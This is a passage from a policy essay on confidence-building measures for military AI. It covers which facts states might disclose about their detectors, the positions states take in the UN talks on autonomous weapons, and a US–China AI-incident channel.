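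Fujimoto and Benz mention the trade-off when discussing opposing views, and reply that all parties will have to compromise. Their reply doesn't settle which facts a state should disclose, and Daley's article doesn't settle this for weapons either. His feedback loop is also weaker for safety information than for arms control. A state that warns others about its detector hasn't promised to limit anything, so nobody needs to prove that it is cheating. The recipients only need to believe the warning, and a state rarely gains by exaggerating its detector's failures.

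There is more reason to doubt good news, such as a high minimum score, than bad news. Daley suggests letting a cleared or jointly trusted panel test monitoring methods, keep its own methods secret and publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. It might help if a panel of allied engineers did the same for a detector's trials. An opponent would then learn only the figures that the owner had decided were safe to release.

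### Where governments stand

Governments have mostly discussed these measures in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The group of experts that holds the talks adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019 and put confidence-building measures on its agenda in 2023 and 2024. In the official papers and statements that Puscas cites, states disagree about whether such measures can replace law. The Non-Aligned Movement, Pakistan and a group of ten states that includes Argentina and the Philippines say that voluntary measures must not replace a binding treaty. Britain told the group in 2023 that a treaty could not by itself provide the necessary risk reduction and confidence-building, and Türkiye wanted to begin with voluntary measures. Russia also sees a role for them. A government's general support for confidence-building measures is therefore little indication of what it would disclose, and by 2024 states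 had barely discussed in any UN forum what the measures would contain.

Other official efforts are similarly general. International summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 ended in non-binding statements. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked for governments' views on military AI in resolution 79/239. A government can answer such a request by stating principles, without mentioning any system it owns.

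In September 2026 the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China. The two countries signed similar agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued.

Such a channel can be useful with very little technical content. An officer who reports that a drone has lost its way and isn't attacking tells the other side what it needs to know for the next hour without helping it lead another drone astray. The other side will probably ask why the drone got lost. If the reason is that the drone depends on a single navigation signal, the owner may prefer to say only that it has grounded the rest of the fleet.
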